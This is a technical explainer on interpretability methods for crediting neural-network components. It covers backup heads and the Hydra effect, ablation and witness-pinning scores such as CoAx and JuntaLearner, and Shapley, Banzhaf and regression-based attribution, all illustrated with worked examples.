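*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption. The name movers produce the effect, and the backups would produce it if the name movers were removed. Overdetermination would mean several components producing the same effect at the same time, for example because a neuron they all feed has reached its maximum. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where the effects of parallel causes usually add.

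Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they already know and test which others become important. With overdetermination they have no such starting point and must search over sets of components. Mueller adds that ordinary ablation would still find the main component in preemption, but this is true only if the backup replaces it incompletely. A complete backup would hide the main component's effect, as Billy's rock hides the effect of Suzy's throw.

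Mueller argues that missing even a few redundant components can matter, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. The omissions would then hide more of the redundantly encoded behaviour than of the rest.

Pinning can also give a component too much credit. In both toy models from the previous section, the name movers add 3 to the logit difference. In one, another head adds 1 when the name movers are removed (recruitment), and in the other, it subtracts 1 while they are active (release).

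| | Recruitment | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Intact logit difference | 3 | 2 |
| After removing the name movers | 1 | 0 |
| After removing them with the other head pinned | 0 | −1 |
| Removal effect, nothing pinned | 2 | 2 |
| Removal effect, other head pinned | 3 | 3 |

The pinned effect of 3 suits recruitment but overstates the name movers' net value under release. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure as release, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote saves a life, so the definition counts it as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because the bodyguard's own act prompted the poisoning it neutralised.

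### Gates and blocked gradients

Two methods that need less compute deal with part of the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* treats any circuit as a combination of the AND and OR gates described earlier and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount, and both removal and restoration detect it.

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without its backup components because an OR gate needs only one of its inputs. If we ablate everything outside the circuit, the behaviour survives as long as the circuit includes one input of each OR gate and all inputs of the other gates. If we ablate the circuit itself, the behaviour disappears only if the circuit includes all inputs of each OR gate, though one input of each AND gate is enough. The smallest circuit for one test is therefore incomplete for the other. Even the full list of inputs doesn't determine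 which input gets the credit, because an OR gate shows only that either input suffices, not which one produced the outcome.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of measuring removal effects in large models. Measuring every effect exactly takes one run per component, and a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each position separately. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's output between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the performance measure changes with that output.

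The gradient estimate can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 3 directly but causes another layer to subtract 2.5, so its removal effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the subtraction as 3, the estimate is 0. Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, takes the absolute value of each resulting estimate, and averages over the layers. In this example, blocking the layer that subtracts gives an estimate of 3. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding that layer at its intact output, so GradDrop in effect uses each layer in turn as a witness.

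In one test on Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three important neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their removal effects, a sign of strong cancellation. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt. GradDrop still estimates the ordinary removal effect, which is small for any component with a good backup, and Kramár and colleagues expect it to offset this problem only to some degree. Holding one layer fixed also can't stop backups in several layers from compensating.

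### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues take the search that preemption allows and turn it into a score. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) starts from a set S of components that the analyst already knows, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, it measures two effects on the logits:

intact effect = logits(nothing ablated) − logits(u ablated)

conditional effect = logits(S ablated) − logits(S and u ablated)

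The score is the size of a head's conditional effect minus the size of its intact effect. A backup head scores highly because its conditional effect is larger. A head whose two effects are the same size scores 0, however important it is.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. An effect that raises every logit equally has size zero, since it leaves the probabilities the same. The calculation doesn't require prompts labeled with the right answer.

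CoAx compares the size of a component's effect before and after the damage but ignores its direction, which affects the kind of compensation it can find. A suppressing head that suppresses less after the damage gets a negative score because its effect has shrunk. A head that goes from lowering the answer by 1 to raising it by 1 scores 0 if its effect on other tokens doesn't change. CoAx therefore favours recruitment, where a component's effect grows after the damage, over release, where a suppressing head suppresses less.

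### Why intact measurements can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a large class of scores. Their construction has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with activation 1. The output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change in logits that produces the behaviour, and q is 1 while S is present and 0 after its removal. In the intact model the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is also 0. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. The two components have the same activation, the same gradient and the same removal effect, so any score calculated from those three quantities must rate them equally. Once S is gone, the bracket equals b, and ablating b removes the whole behaviour while ablating n still does nothing.

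The proof covers scores that use measurements of one component at a time. It doesn't rule out using relations between components to find backups in the intact model, where real backups are rarely inactive. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts identifies the IOI backups almost as well as CoAx and requires no ablation.

The conditional effect of u when S is ablated equals the joint effect of S and u minus the joint effect of S alone. If we expand both joint effects into interactions, every term without u cancels, leaving u's effect in the intact network plus its interactions with every nonempty subset of S. In the earlier example where any one of three components is enough, all single effects and pairwise interactions are 0. If we ablate two of the components, the conditional effect of the third is 1, so one extra measurement reveals a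 dependence on the third component that no test of pairs would find.

The sum gives the exact change in logits, but it doesn't show the separate terms, which can cancel. Higher-order terms mattered little in the IOI circuit. A version of the score with only pairwise interactions ranked the backups nearly as well as the full score (0.927 against 0.941 on the measure below), though it took 567 runs of the model instead of 283.

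### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well the score picks out the eight documented backup name movers in GPT-2 small from 141 candidate heads. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of removal effect | Intact | 0.603 |
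| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Size of conditional effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution | Both | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the states before and after the removal. The gradient method does almost as well as CoAx when we take the difference between its scores in those two states. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates are correct, a method can also have a high ROC-AUC and still produce many false positives. CoAx's top eight heads included four of the documented backups, and its top 20 included six.

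The test is partly circular. Wang and colleagues chose these backups for their response to the loss of the name movers, which explains why growth in direct contribution does best. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little directly. Three of its five heads were documented backups. On this set, CoAx scored 0.983 and the size of the removal effect scored 0.444.

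The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change to the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, so the signal isn't a general response to damage. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688. The analyst must therefore supply the primary set, because CoAx can't find it. Removing a single name mover still gave 0.94, so knowing part of the set is enough in this circuit. Adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers did more harm than leaving two of them out, lowering the figure to 0.74.

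### Do the heads it finds carry the repair?

A head may respond to the removal of other heads without affecting the model's output. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads, called witnesses, at their intact outputs. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which raised the removal effect of the name movers from 0.28 to 0.85.

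That is still far below the 2.52 that the name movers contribute directly in the intact model. The backups provide only part of the compensation. After the removal, their total direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39.

Freezing the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90 beyond that from removing the name movers, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the eight heads whose activity was most similar to that of the name movers caused a loss of 1.97. A larger loss shows that the frozen heads matter, but it doesn't show that they are the backups.

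Gong and colleagues also checked whether the new heads complete the circuit. They kept only the circuit active, replaced the other heads with their averages, and measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed the name movers. Incompleteness is the gap between this fall and the fall in the full model. It was 0.47 without any backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, 0.24 with CoAx's eight heads and 0.50 with random heads. Heads chosen by the size of their conditional effect gave the lowest figure, 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup, so a circuit can match the model's overall response with the wrong heads.

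The opposite test removed the name movers together with CoAx's eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences in the two cases were 0.99 apart on average, a large gap when the intact value is 2.57, though Gong and colleagues call the match close. Using random heads instead of CoAx's gave a gap of 1.24. CoAx did better on the full output distribution, where its divergence from the documented result was 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

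### Other circuits and other models

No other model has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with a reference measure obtained by freezing heads. In GPT-2 small, they removed four kinds of head (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt formats for each. They then froze each of the other heads in turn to measure how much of the repair it did. The CoAx ranking correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123, so the score is a weak guide to which heads do the repair.

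They also tested eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated text. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with the ten other heads that CoAx ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. CoAx's choice did more damage in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. GradDrop, applied to the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised both averages, with a ratio of about 22 for either method. Without it, CoAx's average was 3.6.

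These results don't show that conditioning on a removed set helps in larger models. The comparison also favors selections that do more damage to the task. Gong and colleagues reject damage as a criterion in GPT-2 small, where the selections that hurt the task most were furthest from the documented backups.

### Averaging over witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, avoid the need for a known primary set by pinning components at random. They divide the network into three groups. They ablate a set M with activations from a corrupted prompt, pin a set W of later components at their clean values, and let everything else respond. The effect is

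removal effect of M given W = performance(M intact, W pinned) − performance(M ablated, W pinned)

For restoration, the run starts from the corrupted prompt, so the witnesses keep their corrupted values. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of M and W and call the result a witness-integrated set effect.

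In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the averaging reverses the ranking of the name movers and the backups. The ordinary removal effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, while the effects with witnesses were 1.16 and 0.60. The new order agrees with what the heads do in the intact model. But part of the 1.16 probably comes from holding the negative name movers' suppression in place, as in the release example, because those heads come after two of the three name movers and can also serve as witnesses.

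The average depends on how often we pin each component as a witness. In the recruitment example, the name movers score 2 if we never pin the other head, 3 if we always pin it and 2.5 if we pin it half the time. If we pin everything downstream, a component can affect the output only through its own term in the sum and the final normalisation. The removal effect then becomes the direct effect, and heads that work by passing information to later heads lose their credit.

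Ablating M can also expose a backup without random witnesses. If M contains both the main component and its backup, the ablation measures their joint effect without any pinning.

### JuntaLearner

Sampling enough sets to score each component separately is too slow for large models. JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues built on this effect, learns which sets are worth testing:

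1. Give every attention head an inclusion score, starting at 0.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to the scores and keeping the k highest.
3. For each set, choose witnesses at random from the later heads. The analyst decides whether to pin none, half or all of them.
4. Ablate the set, hold the witnesses fixed, and measure the removal effect on a batch of prompts.
5. Use gradients to raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the effect larger, and repeat.
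6. Reduce k once the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out.

In GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 heads. The large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads are disabled together, and the small sets distinguish the heads that matter from those drawn with them by chance.

JuntaLearner makes its final ranking by adding up the gradients recorded during training, after normalising each step and limiting how much any single step can count. It doesn't rank heads by their inclusion scores because the training algorithm rescales each update, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end with the same score as a head with a small effect on every step. The highest-ranked heads form the circuit, and a single run gives circuits of every size.

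### Faithfulness, necessity and specificity

A circuit can support a behaviour that the model would keep without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore test each circuit in three ways, always relative to the drop in performance from ablating all the candidate heads:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of that drop that the model avoids if we ablate every head except those in the circuit.
- **Necessity**, which the paper calls "kill", is the share of the drop that occurs if we ablate only the circuit.
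- **Specificity**, which the paper calls "net", is the necessity of the circuit for its own task minus its average necessity for the model's other tasks.

If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0. If the behaviour needs both, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1. Measuring specificity also helps, because ablating a head that every task relies on does great damage without showing where the model carries out the task we are studying.

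Full ablation is an awkward reference point, as we saw earlier, and by this formula GPT-2 small's IOI circuit would have a necessity of 1.29. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap the values at 1, which hides the excess without explaining it. They then average each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so circuits of one or two heads count as much as circuits of ten or twenty.

### Fifteen comparisons

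The main experiment covers five tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking objects in boxes) in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over the 15 task–model combinations, and its last column gives the lowest specificity among them. MAttr (Matryoshka Attribution) is another learned ranking from 2026.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Necessity | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
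|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Removal effect, with sign | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Removal effect, ignoring sign | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The default version performs about as well as ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone, from most helpful to most harmful. It does better on worst-case specificity, but the averages differ by at most 0.01. Keeping the sign of the removal effect matters much more, because ignoring it ranks harmful heads among the helpful ones and worsens every measure by 0.07 to 0.09.

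For each model, task and measure, Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of the 24 to 76 settings they had tried, so some of the tuned version's lead is luck. An analyst with a new task would have to run a similar search to get comparable results.

Pinning witnesses contributed little to these numbers. The default settings for all three models pin none, so by default JuntaLearner ranks heads by the joint effects of sets, without the mechanism that reversed the IOI ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their runs to estimate each setting's effect. Pinning every available witness lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. The drops were only 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations of the statistical model's uncertainty, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they show no benefit.

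On Qwen, pinning all witnesses raised specificity somewhat but lowered faithfulness and necessity by more, relative to the uncertainty. Settings with pinned witnesses still gave the highest specificity on all five tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen's backup heads may serve several tasks, but they didn't test this and don't explain when pinning helps. One likely reason for the losses elsewhere is that pinning every later head blocks the route early heads use to pass on information. IOI depends on that route because its S-inhibition heads act mainly by steering the name movers.

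Testing sets of heads instead of single heads has better support. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three measures in all three models, compared with drawing single heads throughout, although each gain was smaller than the uncertainty. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models, because the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while measuring the effect of removing each head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than measuring every head.

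How a method is trained also affects which ranking looks best. MAttr learns by keeping a set of components and ablating the rest, as in the faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner ablates the set itself, as in the necessity test. MAttr beat the default JuntaLearner on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, but lost on necessity in 12 and on specificity in 13.

CoAx scores are differences between variances, and JuntaLearner scores are sums of clipped gradients, so neither set adds up to the logit difference. The scores can rank a backup head above an irrelevant one, but they don't measure what share of the behaviour each head accounts for.

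## Can the Shapley value divide a behaviour among components?

Unlike the scores from conditional ablation and JuntaLearner, Shapley values always add up to the whole behaviour. The two-component cases at the start had only two orders to average over. For a whole network, the average depends on the performance of every subset of components, and nobody would ever run most of those subsets as networks.

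### Components as players

The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which asks how a group that earns something together should divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his answer in 1953. As Shapley later put it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), a player's value is the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a neural network the players are components, and a coalition is a subset of components left intact while we ablate the rest. A value function v gives the worth of each coalition:

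v(S) = performance with only S intact − performance with everything ablated

Performance can be the logit difference, accuracy, or minus the loss. The subtraction makes the empty coalition worth 0. With n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to the coalition S. With three components, the first bracket is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

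Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if we add two value functions together, each component's share of the total is the sum of its two separate shares.

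If a game has value c when every component in a particular group is intact and 0 otherwise, the first three conditions require an equal split of c within the group and 0 for every other component. Any value function is a sum of such games, one for each group, where c may differ between groups and may be negative. By additivity, each component's share must then be the sum of its shares in these games.

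### An upstream head, a main head and a backup

Suppose an early head U collects information that the later heads need. A main head P uses it to write the answer, and a weaker backup B writes the answer when P is missing. Performance is 1 with U and P intact, whether or not B is there. It is 0.7 with only U and B, and 0 for every other coalition. There are six orders in which we could restore the three heads:

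| Order | U adds | P adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| U, B, P | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P, U, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, U, P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, P, U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.617 | 0.267 | 0.117 |

The equal-split argument gives the same numbers. U and P contribute 1 as a pair, U and B contribute 0.7 as a pair, and the three together add a further −0.7, because having two heads that can write the answer does not improve it. U gets half of each pair's amount and a third of the triple's, which is 0.5 + 0.35 − 0.233 = 0.617.

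| Measure | U | P | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Restoration effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.617 | 0.267 | 0.117 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.175 |

The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, averages the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every coalition rather than to every coalition size. P adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to U, 0 to B, and 0.3 to U and B together, so its Banzhaf value is 0.325. The difference in weights matters more in large networks, because most coalitions contain about half the components. For a head in GPT-2 small, about 95% of the coalitions of the other 143 heads contain between 60 and 83 heads, so the Banzhaf value describes the head's effect when about half of the other heads are ablated.

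Banzhaf values don't sum to the total because they drop the efficiency condition. Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, distinguish between describing a player's prospects in a game and dividing the proceeds fairly, and only fair division needs shares that add up. P's Banzhaf value of 0.325 therefore describes its prospects, not a 32.5% share of the behaviour.

Shapley values that sum to 1 don't make the network additive. If each value were a fixed contribution, ablating U would leave a performance of 0.383, but it leaves 0. Ablating B would lower performance by 0.117, but performance doesn't change.

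### What a share of the loss means

If performance is minus the loss, the full network's worth is the loss with every component ablated minus the loss with all of them intact. The Shapley shares divide this reduction among the components and leave out the loss that the intact network still has. A component with a 20% share lowers the loss by a fifth of this reduction, averaged over all orders in which the components can be restored.

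That gap depends on how we ablate, and in the earlier example of recovered loss it was either 7 or 2. The ablation method can also reverse the order of the shares. Suppose component X writes nearly the same output on every text, and later layers rely on it, while Y's output varies with the text:

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, intact | 3 | 3 |
| Loss, X ablated | 8 | 3.5 |
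| Loss, Y ablated | 5 | 4.5 |
| Loss, both ablated | 10 | 5 |
| X's share | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.5 of 2 (25%) |
| Y's share | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1.5 of 2 (75%) |

The effects add up exactly in both columns, so no interaction is involved. The order reverses because only zero ablation removes X's constant output.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss the same dependence for model inputs. They interpret Shapley values as the answer to a contrastive question, such as why the model gave this prediction rather than its average prediction. They object that the average may be an output nobody would have expected. For components, the contrast is with the fully ablated network, so a component's percentage share means little unless the researcher also reports how that network performs.

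The choice of metric changes the shares too. If X contributes 4 logits of a 6-logit margin and Y contributes 2, their shares of the margin are 67% and 33%. If the metric is the loss instead, their shares are 58% and 42%, because whichever component is added first removes most of the loss.

### From brain lesions to image filters

Neuroscientists faced the problem first, in lesion studies, which infer what part of a brain does from what an animal or patient loses when that part is damaged. Most of these studies consider one lesion at a time, but *Causal localization of neural function* (2004) points out that single lesions reveal little about elements that interact. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's share from experiments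 that disable several elements at once. Early versions needed the network's exact or approximate performance under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* aimed to remove this requirement for the small networks that control simulated evolved agents.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, brought the method to large image classifiers. Their components are convolutional filters, each of which scans an image for a pattern, and they ablate a filter by fixing its output at its average. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. An exact calculation would need 2^17,216 coalitions, so they estimate the values in three steps:

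1. Sampling. Put the filters in a random order, ablate them one after another, and record how much performance each ablation costs. The average over many random orders approaches the Shapley value.
2. Truncation. Stop when performance falls below a set threshold, and count the remaining filters in that order as adding nothing.
3. Selection. Keep a confidence interval for every filter. In each new round, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest value, since the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. This is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, the general name for methods that spend limited trials on the most informative options.

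In SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to classify faces by gender, plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The selection step cut that to under 10,000 for most filters, and truncation gave roughly another tenfold reduction. The selection step aims to find the top 100 filters, so it doesn't guarantee accurate values, though here they closely matched those from plain sampling (R² of 0.975).

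Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient method, it took twice as many removals to reduce accuracy to chance. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their importance for single classes. For "carousel", removing the top 10 left 20% accuracy with the Shapley ranking and 64% with conductance. Across the four classes they show, the Shapley ranking also did better overall than ranking filters by the effect of removing each one alone.

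These tests show that the ranking finds filters the network can't do without. They don't test how credit is divided, because any method that ranked the same 20 filters first would do equally well. More of the top 100 filters are in early layers, as we would expect from the example above, where the upstream head had no substitute and got the largest share.

The Shapley formula divides only the network's gain over its fully ablated version, although Ghorbani and Zou write that the values sum to the network's full performance. The two totals are nearly equal for Inception-v3, because a classifier guessing among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong. They are far apart for SqueezeNet, whose test images are split 60–40 between two classes. A network that gives every face the same answer scores 60% or 40%, and the intact network scores 98%, which leaves 38 or 58 points to divide.

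Shapley values can also identify harmful filters. Ghorbani and Zou calculated how much each filter in SqueezeNet contributed to accuracy on a racially balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, they calculated each filter's contribution to the success of an attack that alters images to fool the classifier. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were gone could still design a new attack.

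### Recent uses

A game with few players has few coalitions to run. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides the credit of a single attention head among three players, which are its query, key and value inputs. The head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to attend, and then copies a value vector from the positions it attends to. Each input can come from the clean prompt or the corrupted one, which makes eight coalitions per head, few enough to run them all. The worth of a coalition is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

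In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the query gets most of the credit for the name movers, which fits the account that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention. The key gets most of the credit for the S-inhibition heads. Saurez and colleagues use the three shares as weights to pass a head's credit back to the earlier components that supplied each input. The analysis covers only the final token position. It also divides credit for the head's own output, not the model's performance, so it doesn't capture any compensation by later heads.

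*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small open language model, on 500 school mathematics problems. The heads with the largest values are in layers 8 to 16 of 22. The estimate uses only pairwise interactions, so it credits each component with its own effect plus half of each interaction with another component. These credits can be badly wrong when some components act as backups for others. In the three-head example, this method gives U 0.85, P 0.5 and B 0.35, a total of 1.7 for a behaviour worth 1.

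Other researchers need only the ranking of components. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, train an image classifier on a series of tasks and, after each one, freeze the filters with the highest Shapley values so that later training can't overwrite them. On ImageNet divided into 10 tasks, the classifier reached 41.3% accuracy without storing old images, compared with 40.15% for a rival method that stored 20,000 of them.

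### Fitting a line to random ablations

Scoring components to predict the network's output takes less computation. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate thousands of random sets of components and fit a linear model to the results. Their method, COAR, gives each component a score so that the sum of the intact components' scores, plus a constant, predicts the output as closely as possible. The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and each example gets its own scores.

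In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, predictions fitted to 100,000 random ablations of 5% of the filters were tested on new random sets of the same size. They correlated with the true outputs at 0.65 on average, which corresponds to about 42% of the variance. The best of the other methods, which used the effects of removing single filters, reached 0.34. The fit also weakens at ablation sizes not used in training. In a smaller network, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated, as in training, and 0.68 with 15% ablated.

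The scores are useful for editing. Ablating eight filters that COAR selected lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. COAR's scores were also predictive in two language models, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi-2.

What a fitted score measures depends on how much of the network we ablate. If we ablate each component independently with the same probability, the best-fitting score for a component is its average marginal contribution to the random coalitions that result. For the three-head example:

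| Chance of ablating each component | U | P | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.983 | 0.318 | 0.033 | 1.335 |
| 50% (Banzhaf value) | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.175 |
| 95% | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average over all chances from 0 to 100% (Shapley value) | 0.617 | 0.267 | 0.117 | 1 |

At a 5% removal rate, the scores are close to the removal effects of 1, 0.3 and 0. At 95%, they are close to the restoration effects, which are all 0. COAR's scores for ResNet-50 are therefore closer to removal effects than to Shapley values. They predict better than removal effects, probably because each score averages over many slightly damaged networks and the fit accounts for the effects of removing several filters at once.

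The total of the COAR scores is also arbitrary. Shah and colleagues ablate the same number of components every time, so adding 0.1 to every score and lowering the regression's constant term to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The regression determines only the differences between scores, and their overall level depends on the fitting software, so the scores can't be used as percentages without a further rule that sets the total.

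The same is true of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), called MAttr in the previous section. It scores MLP layers and neurons as well as heads, but its task does not require the scores to add up.

### Credit for a dormant backup

In the example, B does nothing in the intact network but still gets 0.117. Without B, the behaviour would require both U and P, and each would get 0.5. Adding B lowers P's share by 0.233, half of which goes to B and half to U.

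A perfect backup, B, makes this clearer. If U and B together also score 1, P and B are interchangeable and get 1/6 each, although only P writes the answer. With k interchangeable writers, U gets k/(k + 1) and each writer gets 1/(k(k + 1)). If the three IOI name movers and their eight backups were perfect substitutes that all relied on one upstream component, each would get 1/132, or less than 1%.

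Ghorbani and Zou may have observed such dilution. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. It tolerated the removal of almost half its filters, lowest values first, but removing the 30 filters with the highest values still ruined its performance.

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for input features. Adding an exact copy of one feature changes the original features' shares, even though the model makes the same predictions on all real data. For components, the analogous choice is whether to count P and B as one player or two. They get 0.5 as one player, but their separate shares sum to 0.383.

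One reply is that the direct effect already measures what each component does in the intact run, and the Shapley value was never meant to. B gets 0.117 because it can do the job in some of the networks we average over, and a researcher who wants to know which components could support the behaviour may want to count that.

Another reply is to average over fewer orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the symmetry condition and use only orders that put causes before their effects. If we allow only orders in which P comes before B, the shares become 2/3 for U, 1/3 for P and 0 for B, which still sum to 1. But if we also put U before P, as their layers suggest, only one order remains and P gets everything. The result depends heavily on what we assume beforehand, which Kumar and colleagues count as a serious limitation. We also need to know which head is the backup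 before we can exclude it.

### Coalitions that never occur

A trained network always runs with all its components, but the Shapley value gives coalitions of three heads as much total weight as coalitions of 140. Training never shaped how a language model behaves with only three working heads, so its behaviour in that state may have little to do with how it works when intact.

Kumar and colleagues make this point about input features, where estimating a share means feeding the model combinations of values that can't occur together. They cite work in which researchers built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on such artificial inputs, so they pass a Shapley-based fairness audit. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one, and suggests this happens partly because the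 formula counts sets of features that it should exclude.

Every ablation study shares this weakness to some extent, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge it for their own scores. Its severity depends on the fraction of components ablated. Ablating 5% of the components keeps the network close to its normal state, but the scores then no longer sum to the total and give B almost no credit.

Replacing components' outputs with activations from real prompts instead of zeros makes each output realistic on its own, but the combination can still be one that no prompt would produce. Leaving out the unrealistic coalitions would require a rule for identifying them, and Shapley's formula uses the worth of every coalition. Game theorists have developed versions for games in which the worth of only some coalitions is known, but those versions need extra assumptions to make up for the missing values.

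### The disputed axiom

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition are easy to defend, but additivity is harder. In a textbook passage that Kumar and colleagues quote, the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, many other divisions are possible. One meets the other three conditions by giving each dummy component its own worth and splitting the remainder equally among the rest. In the example, U, P and B would get one third each.

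Researchers average a network's performance over many prompts, and the additivity axiom guarantees that a component's share of that average is the average of its shares on the separate prompts. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't pool their test data but can each calculate the shares for their own patients and then combine the results.

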